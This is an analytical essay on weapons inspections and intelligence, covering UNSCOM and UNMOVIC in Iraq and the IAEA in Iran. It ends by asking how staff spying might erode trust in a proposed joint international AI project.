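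The best Cold War example is the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because the two sides negotiated over the same weapons twice. From 1980 to 1983 the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would have seen too much of American industry. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, which produced the treaty, the Americans proposed to watch a single missile factory with a sensor that would recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Mikhail Gorbachev had taken over in Moscow in the meantime, so the sensor does not fully explain the agreement, but Soviet leaders had also concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it.

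Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, and the trade-off may have caused only part of them. They also suggest a possible solution, in which a third party inspects and reports only whether the state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the third party, however, and Coe and Vaynman cite the reported American penetration of UNSCOM as an example of what can go wrong.

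### Obstruction and its dates in Iraq

Iraq was hiding things long before inspectors carried scanners, so the eavesdropping of 1996 cannot explain its early secrecy. It secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, an announcement of a lecture by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* says Iraq did not keep the records that could have proved this. Iraq also denied its biological weapons programme until 1995. Iraqi officials may have feared American spies from the beginning, but their need to conceal weapons programmes is a simpler explanation for those years.

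From 1996, Iraqi obstruction regularly caused crises. The Security Council passed resolutions about Iraq's failure to cooperate in June 1996, June and October 1997, and September and November 1998. In late 1997 Iraq refused to admit American inspectors. UNSCOM had started eavesdropping in 1996, but it had also started sending teams to the premises of the Special Republican Guard and the security services, so we cannot tell from the timing alone which one Iraq was resisting. However, Iraqi guards could see the teams at the gate, while the scanners were secret. According to later accounts by inspectors and journalists, Iraq was reading some of UNSCOM's faxes and knew about its cooperation with Israel by early 1998. If so, Iraq by then had specific knowledge of intelligence work as well as a general suspicion.

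The Arms Control Association's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq* describes the final sequence of events. Iraq suspended inspections on 5 August 1998. The Security Council offered a comprehensive review of Iraq's compliance if it resumed cooperation, but would not promise that the review would lift sanctions. On 31 October Iraq stopped UNSCOM's routine monitoring as well. On the same day President Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which gave American support to Saddam Hussein's opponents. Iraq gave way on 14 November, when the United States and Britain were about to bomb, and the inspectors were back at work four days later.

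On 15 December the two inspection bodies reported on those few weeks. The IAEA said that it had received enough cooperation to do its job. For UNSCOM, Butler reported missing documents, new forms of obstruction and some inspections that Iraq had blocked outright. Both bodies were dealing with the same government in the same month, but only UNSCOM was pursuing the security services, so the contrast fits the idea that Iraq was shielding them. It could also be explained by UNSCOM having more unanswered questions, above all about biological weapons. A third possibility is that Butler had coordinated with Washington, as Russian, Chinese and UN officials told reporters, though he denied it.

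Washington and London had ordered the attack on 13 December, two days before Butler submitted his report, because they expected it to be negative. UNSCOM pulled its staff out and the bombing began on 16 December. Iraq then declared UNSCOM's mission over. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, said on 21 December that Iraq would discuss monitoring only after the Council lifted sanctions.

The first press reports of eavesdropping appeared on 6 January 1999, after the inspections had ended, so they cannot have been the cause. They also did not start the campaign against UNSCOM on the Security Council. France had already proposed turning UNSCOM into a long-term monitoring body, and Russia and China were already calling for Butler's removal. Arms Control Today wrote that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, and they must have made UNSCOM much harder to save. But in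 March 1999, when Celso Amorim's panel was recommending that inspections continue, the Arms Control Association wrote that Iraq's refusal had effectively killed the existing programme.

### What the bombers hit

The four days of bombing, which the Americans called Operation Desert Fox, are the best public evidence of whether Iraq was right to worry about what inspectors learned. Conversino (2005), in *Operation DESERT FOX*, an article on a US Air Force university website, lists the 97 sites that American and British forces hit:

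| Category | Sites |
|---|---|
| Air defence | 32 |
| Command and control | 20 |
| Security units, including the Special Republican Guard | 18 |
| Weapons industry, nearly all of it for missiles | 11 |
| Republican Guard headquarters and barracks | 9 |
| Airfields | 6 |
| Oil refinery | 1 |

Command centres, security units and the Republican Guard together account for 47 sites, more than four times as many as the weapons plants. The blog Musings on Iraq (2012) similarly counts 49 strikes on parts of the government, including three palaces. The Los Angeles Times' *Strikes Focus on Clear and Present Danger* reported that the bombers hit the headquarters of the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, whose communications UNSCOM had been recording since 1996. According to The Independent, officials justified such attacks as blows against the concealment of weapons. The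 British government classed 30 of the targets as part of Iraq's weapons programmes, a number that is hard to reach without counting the security units.

Suspected chemical and biological plants were not on the list. The Defense Secretary, William Cohen, said this was because of the risk to civilians. On 18 December he denied that the United States was trying to destabilise the regime, though a day earlier he had accepted that attacks on the guards could have that effect. In *Air Power against Iraq*, an analysis for the Washington Institute published days after the bombing, Eliot Cohen (1998) suggests that one unacknowledged goal was to shake the regime's hold on power.

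The target list is much better evidence of what Washington wanted to destroy than of how it found the targets. Satellites could photograph a large headquarters building, and American pilots had learned about Iraq's air defences from years of patrolling the no-fly zones. Eliot Cohen credited seven years of intelligence work with making the targeting more precise, but he did not say how much of it came through UNSCOM. Conversino says the planners benefited from what UNSCOM had gathered on both the weapons programmes and the security apparatus. Officials told reporters the same in 1999, though they played down the value of UNSCOM's information.

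Conversino's most specific example involves no spying. UNSCOM's inspectors had catalogued where, inside the missile plants, Iraq kept the equipment that would be hardest to replace under sanctions. They needed the catalogue to monitor the plants, as the Council had instructed, but it was also a very good list of bombing targets. A perfectly honest inspection body would have produced the same catalogue, and its member governments could have used it in the same way if they could read it.

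The strikes seem to have badly hurt the forces guarding Saddam Hussein. Later estimates put the dead at about 600 from the Special Republican Guard and 800 from the Republican Guard. The strikes did less for disarmament. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies set up after the 2003 invasion to investigate Iraq's weapons programs, reported in 2004 that missile work accelerated after the inspectors left. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years before the bombing, so the strikes did not cause its fears, but they gave it strong grounds for refusing to let UNSCOM back.

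### What the captured records add

Coe and Vaynman take most of their evidence on Iraq from Gregory Koblentz's 2018 study of captured records. On tapes from those records, Saddam Hussein and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime's internal security. The worry was realistic because the United States was supporting coup plots against him at the time. Inspectors wanted to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Organization, which both guarded him and hid weapons material. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places of this kind.

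That pattern is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because from 1996 UNSCOM aimed its most aggressive inspections at these places, so refusals would have been concentrated there whatever Iraq's motive was. But Iraq let inspectors into hundreds of other sites, and the sites it kept closed turned out to hold no weapons stocks. The tapes are also stronger evidence than anything Iraq told the UN, because the speakers were not addressing outsiders.

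Coe and Vaynman think that American leaders were largely unaware of this fear and took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. That is hard to reconcile with the administration's defence of the eavesdropping in January 1999, which relied on this overlap. Officials may still have underestimated how much of Iraq's behaviour the fear explained.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, instead explains Iraq's behaviour mainly by sanctions. Iraq wanted the Council to lift them, but whenever it admitted more about its past weapons, it also proved that it had been lying, which made relief less likely. Continued denial kept the sanctions in place too. The admissions of 1995, for example, convinced inspectors and American leaders that there must be more to find, according to War on the Rocks. Braut-Hegghammer adds that Saddam Hussein could not fully control how his officials carried out his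 orders. According to the Belfer Center, he told them in August 1995 to cooperate fully, but they went on behaving as if they had something to hide.

Koblentz and Braut-Hegghammer disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly explain different things. Braut-Hegghammer's account fits the false declarations and missing documents, and Koblentz's fits the refusals to let inspectors into sites. They do disagree about how far Saddam Hussein wanted to cooperate after 1995. A guard who turned inspectors away from a palace may have been following orders, or may have feared what would happen to him if he let them in.

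Iraq also had little to lose by obstructing inspectors. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) argues that the worst Saddam Hussein expected for delaying them by an hour or two was more sanctions and very limited air strikes, and that he believed the United States must already know he had no weapons. If this is right, he saw little point in risking his own safety to prove he had none.

Some of the trouble may have had little to do with Saddam Hussein. Keiger (2006) compares UNSCOM with the Allied commission that inspected Germany in the 1920s, which also lasted barely seven years. He blames incomplete victories, quarrels among the victors, and inspectors who had no intelligence capabilities of their own, so the inspected state could challenge their impartiality. But Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who thought the supervision of Germany had worked while it lasted. Both could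 be right if the inspections worked technically but the Allies lost the will to maintain them. In that case UNSCOM might have failed even without American eavesdropping.

Coe and Vaynman go too far when they argue that only the trade-off kept Iraq from opening up completely, and that without it the 2003 war would not have happened. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended, which permanent and thorough inspections would have prevented. The model also requires A to reward compliance, and after October 1998 it was doubtful that Washington would reward Saddam Hussein for anything, since its declared policy was to replace him. The Survey Group's search of the country, which Coe and Vaynman cite to show that full transparency was possible, took place after the regime had fallen, so it is poor evidence of what any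 sitting government would have accepted.

Fear for Saddam Hussein's safety was probably the main reason Iraq closed particular buildings to UNSCOM from 1996 onwards. It explains much less of the concealment before 1995. Sanctions were at least as important in Iraq's decisions of autumn 1998, and Iraq repeatedly demanded that they be lifted in return for its cooperation.

### How safeguards in Iran broke down

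Iran had been withdrawing cooperation for years before Israel and the United States bombed it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Coe and Vaynman think the deal already reflected the trade-off. It let the IAEA monitor reactors and centrifuge plants extensively, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Easy access to the bases might have given the United States targeting information. Austin Long, whom they cite, had made a similar argument in The Washington Post under the headline "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal". President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018, and from 2019 Iran expanded its nuclear programme and reduced its cooperation, though it still allowed basic monitoring.

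On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, after years of unanswered questions about uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day. The following month Iran enacted its law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to an anonymous Tehran-based analyst whose account the Stimson Center published in 2025, the law bans inspector access, reporting to the agency and new cameras, and Iran expelled the inspectors on 4 July.

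Iran's break with the IAEA was partial and for a time looked temporary. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran let inspectors return to undamaged facilities such as the Bushehr power plant. On 9 September Iran and the agency signed on to the Cairo Agreement, which set out a process for resuming safeguards at the bombed sites. By 12 November Iran had taken no steps to carry it out and had publicly called it void. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which demanded full cooperation. Nineteen members voted for it, China, Niger and Russia voted against, and twelve abstained. Iran then formally ended the agreement.

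The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and struck some nuclear facilities. In September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to supply information about its nuclear programme, according to Proto Thema's *ΟΗΕ*, a Greek report on the agency's findings. Iran let inspectors into Bushehr from 12 to 15 September. By 13 November the agency could no longer conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material out of weapons work. It normally verifies material like Iran's 60 percent uranium every month, and it had not been able to do so since June 2025.

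### Distrust, attacks and bargaining in Iran

Iran complained about confidentiality from at least 2005, but it still admitted inspectors for most of the next twenty years. Distrust on this point alone therefore cannot explain why cooperation collapsed in the summer of 2025. The bombing explains at least what triggered the collapse. Iran's law suspending cooperation followed within weeks, and in November 2026 Iran was still citing American threats of attack as its reason for refusing talks on inspections.

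The conditions Iran has set are also evidence against spying as the reason it stopped cooperating. According to the Stimson Center, the law ties renewed cooperation to the physical security of nuclear sites, respect for what Iran regards as its right to enrich uranium, and an end to resolutions it considers political. Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, added full sanctions relief, a Security Council condemnation of the attacks and reforms to how the IAEA is run. Those reforms could include better protection of secrets, but nobody in this account made that a separate condition. Iran complained again about confidentiality in November 2026, over the American reward for information. The agency replied on 12 November that it would protect all confidential information, and its report the next day described no progress on access.

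Iran's bargaining motive is easier to see. The anonymous analyst calls the suspension partly defensive and partly "a calculated gambit" to change the terms on which Iran deals with the agency. Inspections are one of the few things Iran can offer in exchange for sanctions relief or a promise not to attack, and it had less reason to allow them without getting something in return after the Board voted against it. This may be why Iran formally ended the Cairo Agreement after the vote of 20 November, rather than after a leak or the discovery of a spy.

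Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, is more critical of Iran. She argues that it has used the attacks to deflect safeguards questions it should have answered long ago, and that it blames the agency's technical staff for the Board's political decisions. She is right that the questions predate the attacks. But she also notes reports that Israel timed its strikes to the Board's finding and used it to justify war. A government in that position might well stop distinguishing between the inspectors who write a report and the Board that acts on it, even if the inspectors have shared nothing improperly.

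Iran may also be hiding something. The agency does not know what has happened to the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and refusing access would be an obvious way to keep it out of sight. But a government that wanted only to protect the uranium from another air strike would also refuse access, because an attacker would need to know where it is. In Iraq the danger came mostly from other secrets close to what the inspectors were looking for, such as those about the president's bodyguards, whereas in Iran the material that inspectors must find is itself the likely target.

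This makes the pattern of access hard to interpret. Bushehr is a power reactor that runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, and inspectors there learn little that would help anyone build a bomb or plan an attack. Iran therefore has good reason to admit them there and keep them away from Isfahan whether it is hiding something, bargaining or afraid of attack. Its handling of the secret enrichment plant at Isfahan is a little more informative. Iran declared the plant to the agency and arranged a visit before the first strikes, so at that point it was prepared to let inspectors see it.

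The attacks therefore seem to be the main reason Iran stopped cooperating, and bargaining over sanctions and guarantees explains much of why cooperation has not resumed. Distrust of the agency made the decision easier to defend at home, but it is probably the weakest of these causes, unless Iran produces evidence that inspection data helped somebody choose the targets in 2025 or 2026.

### Comparing the two cases

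In Iraq, both the spying and the government's fear of it are largely documented, but Iraq was also hiding weapons for the first five years, which could explain why it didn't cooperate. In Iran, nobody has shown that spies worked through the IAEA, and outsiders don't know what officials say in private. But cooperation there collapsed within weeks of a single event, which makes the trigger easier to identify.

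Spying that a state does not know about cannot make it refuse inspectors. If Iraq had not discovered the antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays before The Washington Post described them in March 1999, they had no effect on its decisions in 1998. An inspected state responds to what it suspects, and to what it thinks its enemies would do with the information. Iraq and Iran both had enemies who had bombed them and had spoken openly of removing their governments or destroying their facilities, so neither case shows how much a state would mind some spying by partners who did not intend to attack it.

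According to its publisher's description, Vaynman's later book argues that the trade-off can loosen during a change of leadership or a period of unrest, when adversaries sometimes take a calculated risk on intensive verification. Khamenei's death in February 2026 might have been such an opening, but inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites by mid-November.

Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, nearly four years after the eavesdropping became public. They came from UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, which relied less on loaned staff. That may have reassured Baghdad somewhat, but the American threat to invade surely mattered more. Past spying therefore did not rule out cooperation, at least for a government that hoped to prevent a war by admitting inspectors. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003, before UNMOVIC had finished its work. Iran's leaders have that precedent as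 well as their own experience, since the IAEA was still inspecting their nuclear sites when the bombing began on 13 June 2025.

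## Whether inspectors can use intelligence without serving it

The UN rewrote its rules before it sent inspectors back to Iraq in November 2002. UNMOVIC could accept intelligence from any government, but it was to give none in return, and its inspectors worked for the UN alone. Whether such rules work depends on governments as much as on inspectors. If an intelligence service sends only what helps its own government's case, the inspectors may end up serving it without anyone breaking a rule.

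### What inspectors need from governments

Inspectors need outside information to know where to look. Governments have it, partly because defectors go to them and "do not come knocking at UNMOVIC headquarters", as Hans Blix remarked in June 2000 in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections*. After the Gulf War, the IAEA stopped relying solely on its own field inspections and made more use of information from others, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). Most of this information was public, but some was not, and the Endowment warned that careless vetting would seriously damage the agency's credibility. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both the services and the inspectors, but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements.

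In Iraq, intelligence contributed less than this might suggest. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* (June 2003), Blix said that UNMOVIC had reviewed UNSCOM's records and found that UNSCOM had hardly ever discovered a weapon that Iraq was really concealing. Iraq had declared either the weapons or the sites where they lay, and UNSCOM had destroyed the great majority of them by the end of 1994. Later it learned much more about past programmes, mainly from papers that surfaced after Hussein Kamal's defection, and it condemned some equipment that Iraq had used to make weapons. Since Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its remaining stocks in 1991, this record does not prove that intelligence would fail where hidden weapons exist. But the eavesdropping that began in 1996 and did so much damage to UNSCOM's reputation led to very little disarmament.

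Blix also said that the big revelations about Iraq's nuclear programme came from discussions with Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, a senior Iraqi nuclear official. But he was defending the IAEA, which he had led at the time, and inspectors had used intelligence to find papers on weapon design in the raid of September 1991, Robert Gallucci's favourite example. Discussions and raids probably helped each other, because Iraqi scientists had less reason to lie about a programme after inspectors had read its documents.

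### Why a body that keeps secrets receives more

Governments often keep quiet about evidence that another state is breaking the rules. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials withheld the evidence, although they recognised that publishing it would help get other states to act. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019) try to explain such choices in *The Disclosure Dilemma* and develop the argument in a book, *Secrets in Global Governance*.

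A state that publishes intelligence gains if this puts pressure on the violator, but it also shows the violator how it got the information. The violator will then change telephones if a call was intercepted, or hide a building that was photographed, and may arrest or kill a human source. After the Cuban missile crisis, the head of the CIA complained that publicity about it had impaired American intelligence collection.

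A government could remove the sensitive details and publish only its conclusion, but other states would then have to take the word of an interested party. It could also show the full evidence to a few close allies, but their support may not be enough. Carnegie and Carson suggest that on the IAEA's Board, the United States might trust only Britain and Australia with raw intelligence while needing the votes of countries like Ghana and Estonia.

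Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international body that receives the evidence in confidence, checks it, and publishes a conclusion that other states can believe. The body needs a reputation for being unbiased and good, though not perfect, security. Suppose a state values exposing a violator at 5 and keeping its source at 8. It will not publish the evidence if doing so means losing the source. But if it tells the body in confidence and loses the source only when the body leaks, the expected loss is 8 times the probability of a leak, so it will share as long as that probability is below 5/8, or about 62 percent. If it valued the source at 100, the probability would have to be below 5 percent. A moderately secure body will therefore receive a good deal of useful material but seldom the best. One official at an international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected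 a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but used those systems anyway because most outsiders could not get in.

The chapter *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020) tests the argument using new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and the full set of known proliferation cases. It finds that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

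This is the best systematic evidence on the question, but it has limits. The IAEA tightened its secrecy in the same years that it began environmental sampling and negotiated the Additional Protocol, and after the discovery of Iraq's programme had caused alarm, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate. Disclosures meant to stay secret are also hard to count, and the best protected are presumably the hardest. The number of suspected facilities can differ from the number of actual ones, since a state that hides its work better attracts less suspicion. But more intelligence would normally raise the number of suspected sites, so a fall does suggest that some governments were deterred.

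The study measures what flows into the agency, so it cannot show whether anything flows back. Carnegie and Carson also concede that secrecy gives states with good intelligence a subtle form of influence. These states decide what to disclose and about whom. A one-way rule does not prevent this influence, because it comes with the information the rule allows in.

### What the Amorim panel wrote

The UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel Established Pursuant to the Note* (1999), produced by Celso Amorim's panel, had made the same point about secrecy, saying that states were likely to provide more information to a body whose security they trusted. The panel met twice, in late February and late March, and The Washington Post's story about hidden antennas came out between the two sessions. The report does not mention the story, but some of its recommendations seem to respond to it. Charles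 Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, was one of the panel's twenty members.

Under paragraph 53, everyone the new body appointed would count as an international civil servant under Article 100 of the UN Charter. The UN should hire more people directly, rely less on experts whom governments supplied free of charge, and have every employee sign an enforceable agreement.

Paragraph 55 calls for specifications for all monitoring equipment installed in Iraq, including the power units, and for arrangements for qualified people to maintain it. It also calls for the body to choose and buy new monitoring technology independently. An inspector with a specification could tell whether a relay station contained a part that did not belong there.

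Under paragraph 57, the body should judge information only by its credibility and its relevance to the mandate. Its "substantive relationship with intelligence providers should be one-way only", and nobody should use the monitoring system for purposes the Security Council had not set. But the panel accepted that the body might need to talk to suppliers to clarify what they had sent and refine its own assessments.

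This exception is sensible, but the rule is weakest here because inspectors' questions reveal some of what they know. The panel's other proposals would reduce the need for such questions. It wanted the UN to be able to interpret aerial pictures itself, do more of its own laboratory analysis and have independent funding.

The panel could only make recommendations, but resolution 1284, which the Council passed that December with four abstentions, also called for international civil servants from many countries. Blix took this as a signal that UNMOVIC should not be "any kind of adjunct to western intelligence".

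### How Blix applied the rule

Blix said he was following the practice he had established at the IAEA. One officer would receive all intelligence and assess it critically, because Blix thought there was almost as much disinformation in circulation as valid information. Only he and that officer would see everything, and the supplier would decide whether anyone else could see or use it. UNMOVIC would tell governments what it was interested in, but it was "not in the intelligence-trading business". If he found staff working for another agency, he would throw them out.

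UNSCOM's inspectors gathered at an American base in Bahrain under an arrangement called Gateway. American officers briefed them there before an inspection and debriefed them afterwards, while their memories were fresh. Blix thought this was a bad idea, and UNMOVIC's teams travelled through Cyprus instead. This ended the routine meetings at which inspectors were expected to talk to American officers, though an inspector could still talk to them.

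| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who employed the inspectors | Mostly their own governments | The UN |
| Where teams gathered | An American base in Bahrain | Cyprus |
| Who received intelligence | Several groups, as Blix understood it | One officer and Blix |
| Pictures from above | From governments | From governments and commercial satellites |
| What suppliers got back | Debriefings and shared analysis | Requests for information and, probably, the results of their tips |

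Blix later admitted that UNMOVIC had probably told suppliers what it had or had not found at the sites they named. A rigid reading of his rule would have made them wait for his reports to the Security Council, but he thought a little flexibility was reasonable. I agree if UNMOVIC said only whether a tip had been right, since the supplier already knew about the site and needed the answer to judge its source. A full description of what the inspectors saw would have been harder to justify, because it could have included the guards and the layout. It is more worrying that Blix said "probably", because he had made the rule and was not sure what his own organisation had told the intelligence services.

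He had also designed his system without finding out exactly what had gone wrong in the old one. In 2000 he said he was not sure what UNSCOM had done and saw no need to investigate. His rules were good, but he could have learned from an investigation which equipment to open and which jobs spies had preferred.

Like UNSCOM, UNMOVIC had no duty to keep Iraq's information confidential. It reported to the members of the Security Council, including the two that were preparing to invade. Blix relied mainly on the mandate to protect Iraq. Inspectors were to look for banned weapons, he said, not for Saddam Hussein or anti-aircraft guns.

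### Three and a half months of tips

UNMOVIC inspected Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003. At first it received little intelligence, and Blix asked Secretary of State Colin Powell and National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice for more. The supply improved after the Council passed resolution 1441 in November and after Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, his successor at the IAEA, met President Bush. From about January Blix had no complaint about the number of sites he was given. The United States also helped run UNMOVIC's training courses and offered it equipment.

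The one-way rule therefore did not stop governments from sharing intelligence. But Washington was trying to convince the world that Iraq had weapons, so a UN discovery would have been reward enough. In a quieter year, or in a country that interested Washington less, governments might have wanted something more direct in return. Blix said the same practice had worked at the IAEA, which is some evidence that they would not always insist on this.

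Governments suggested about 100 sites, and the inspectors had time to visit about 30. They found something at only three, and none of the finds involved weapons of mass destruction. One tip led to missile engines that Iraq had imported illegally, and another to a store of nuclear documents that Iraq should have declared but that contained nothing new to the inspectors. British officials later claimed four hits in ten, a much better rate than Blix's three in about 30. The difference seems to depend partly on what counts as a hit, and Blix thought a hit should mean a weapon.

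The more important finds came from ordinary inspection. Inspectors found twelve empty chemical warheads at a site Iraq had declared, and later found four more. After consulting outside experts, they also concluded that the Al Samoud 2, a missile Iraq had been developing openly, exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres. It had flown about 180 kilometres in a test. UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and Iraq had destroyed about 70 before the inspectors had to leave.

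The tips show how little the suppliers knew. They do not prove that intelligence is useless to inspectors, since nobody could have led them to stocks that did not exist. Blix said that by June 2003 American teams had probably gone to the remaining sites and had not found them very helpful either. So the services do not seem to have kept their best information from UNMOVIC to punish it for its one-way rule.

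The dispute over anthrax was a harder test of UNMOVIC's independence. Rod Barton, an Australian inspector, brought Blix what seemed convincing evidence that Iraq still had anthrax. Part of it rested on a CIA document that the Americans would not show to UNMOVIC, and Blix would not vouch for a conclusion he could not check. After reviewing the evidence with his scientists, he decided it was not compelling. If UNMOVIC had passed on the American judgment, the CIA's claim would have gained the UN's authority without anyone at the UN testing it.

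Blix was independent, but privately he shared the general belief that Iraq had kept banned weapons. When a British diplomat showed him London's dossier in September 2002, he found it plausible. His public reports were more careful. UNSCOM had listed weapons as unaccounted for, whereas the dossier said that Iraq had them. On 20 February 2003 he told Tony Blair that he still expected to find prohibited items but that his faith in the intelligence had weakened. He asked whether it would not be paradoxical to invade with 250,000 men and find very little. This was probably the most useful thing UNMOVIC told any supplier of intelligence, but it had no visible effect on the decision to invade.

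Governments could also put public pressure on UNMOVIC. Shortly before the war, American newspapers carried allegations that it had suppressed information about Iraqi drones and cluster bombs. Blix said nobody had raised this in the Security Council, and he blamed lower-level officials for the allegations. UNMOVIC was still examining both items and was not ready to call them violations. An intelligence supplier with a strong interest in the result can do more harm to an inspector's independence through public pressure than by planting an agent.

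Iraq often refused UNSCOM's teams access to sites but never refused UNMOVIC's, though it delayed them for about 15 minutes at one palace. Blix gives some credit to his own more correct manners, but he accepts that American troops on the border were the main reason Iraq gave way. Even under the new rules, Iraqi officials sometimes accused the inspectors of spying.

### The Niger papers

The worst piece of intelligence concerned Iraq's nuclear program, which was the IAEA's responsibility. In the autumn of 2002 Blix began to hear that Iraq had signed a contract to buy uranium oxide from Niger. This struck him as odd, because Iraq would have had to refine and enrich the oxide before it could make a weapon. The IAEA had removed all of Iraq's weapon-usable material by February 1994 and had seen no sign that Iraq still had the plants to produce more.

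According to the Carnegie Endowment, the State Department's intelligence bureau called claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". President Bush still alluded to them in his State of the Union address in January 2003. By Blix's account, when the IAEA finally received copies of the documents, it took less than a day to conclude that they were forgeries. ElBaradei told the Security Council in March that they were not authentic, though Blix thought he should have called them "fake".

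The British government has a partial defence. A British review found that the government had intelligence from several other sources that Iraqi officials had visited Niger to seek uranium, and that it did not have the forged papers when it made its assessment. The review did not defend the papers, which had circulated among Italian, British, American and French officials without anybody stopping them.

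The IAEA quickly did what the Amorim panel wanted a recipient of intelligence to do, but it could do so only because it had the documents. For months governments had repeated the conclusion without supplying the evidence, so the agency had nothing to examine. Carnegie and Carson describe this problem, which arises when a state removes the details from its intelligence. The suppliers may have been protecting a source, but their secrecy kept the agency from exposing the forgery until about two weeks before the invasion.

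### The experts who left

Critics of UNMOVIC complained that it had discarded UNSCOM's experience. UNSCOM's inspectors had spent seven years learning how Iraq hid things. They knew the factories and the officials, and they could tell when somebody had changed his story. A body that uses only its own employees also loses some of the government weapons experts whom Gallucci thought essential, because they may not want to leave a secure job for a temporary UN contract.

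Blix replied that most of the loss had happened before he arrived. At least two-thirds of UNSCOM's staff had left by June 2000, mainly because the work in Baghdad had collapsed at the end of 1998. He did refuse to transfer the others automatically, so they had to say they wanted to stay, and he compared them with outside applicants. Some governments wanted him to start with entirely new people, but he refused because he wanted "both innovation and institutional memory". Ewen Buchanan, for instance, stayed on as spokesman.

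The reply convincingly explains the cause of the loss but does not show that the loss was harmless. UNMOVIC had more than two years to train people before Iraq let them in, time that a body sent in at short notice would not have. The newcomers judged the Iraqi evidence more cautiously than governments did, and they were closer to the truth. Some UNSCOM veterans, including Scott Ritter, had been much surer that Iraq was still armed. Being lied to made inspectors better at noticing lies, but it may also have made them slower to believe that there was nothing left to find.

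### What a staff rule cannot stop

A government that cannot place its people on an inspection team can still eavesdrop on the person who runs it. Several reports of such eavesdropping came out in 2004. In February Clare Short, who had resigned from the British cabinet the year before, said that as a minister she had read transcripts of Kofi Annan's conversations. Blair called her remarks irresponsible but would not say whether they were true. Richard Butler said he had known that governments eavesdropped on him when he ran UNSCOM, and that he had held sensitive talks in a noisy cafeteria or on walks in Central Park.

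That month Blix said he suspected the Americans of bugging his office and his home in New York. He had no proof, but he described a visit shortly before the war from John Wolf, an American assistant secretary of state. Wolf had photographs of Iraqi equipment that Blix believed could only have come from inside UNMOVIC, and would not say how he had got them. Blix thought a member of his staff might have handed them over, or the Americans might have broken into a secure fax line. If a staff member did it, UN contracts had failed to keep information flowing only one way, into UNMOVIC, though they could not have prevented a break-in to the fax line.

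ElBaradei's case is the clearest, because officials described the purpose of the eavesdropping. The Washington Post reported in December 2004 that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepts of his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats. Officials told the newspaper that the administration was searching the intercepts for something that would help remove him from the IAEA, but that the calls showed no misconduct. The Board gave him another term the following year. ElBaradei had contradicted American claims about Iraq before the war, so the intercepts could have become a way to punish an inspector for his findings.

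UN law forbids much of this, since it makes the organisation's premises and papers inviolable, but nobody enforces it against a powerful member. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, quoted by Carnegie and Carson, says most diplomats in New York assume that the United States and others routinely intercept their communications. Heads of inspection bodies can take the same precautions as diplomats and keep their plans off the telephone. But they have to talk to the governments they inspect, whose telephones are also an obvious target. The Americans may have overheard ElBaradei by listening to the Iranian diplomats he was speaking to.

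## What spying by staff would do to trust in a joint AI project

Nobody had set up a joint AI project by the beginning of December 2026. If several governments built a shared laboratory, their scientists would work side by side for years, close to technology that every member's intelligence service would want. UNSCOM's history suggests that some of them would report home. It is a poorer guide to how their colleagues would react, because the spies would be betraying partners rather than a country under inspection. The partners would also have more to lose than Iraq did, since a spy in Iraq could photograph a missile factory but a spy in the laboratory could copy the finished AI system.

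### Who has proposed a joint project

The idea of a joint AI project goes back at least to 2019, when Fischer and Wenger suggested a neutral hub for AI research. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described two possible bodies. A Frontier AI Collaborative, run by governments and companies together, would develop advanced AI and spread it to countries that could not build their own. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computers and models they needed to study how to prevent accidents and misuse. They expected problems with access in both cases, because the Collaborative's models might also have military uses and the Safety Project might struggle to get models to study. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, listed a joint "megaproject" as one way governments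 could use their control over computer chips, but did not recommend it.

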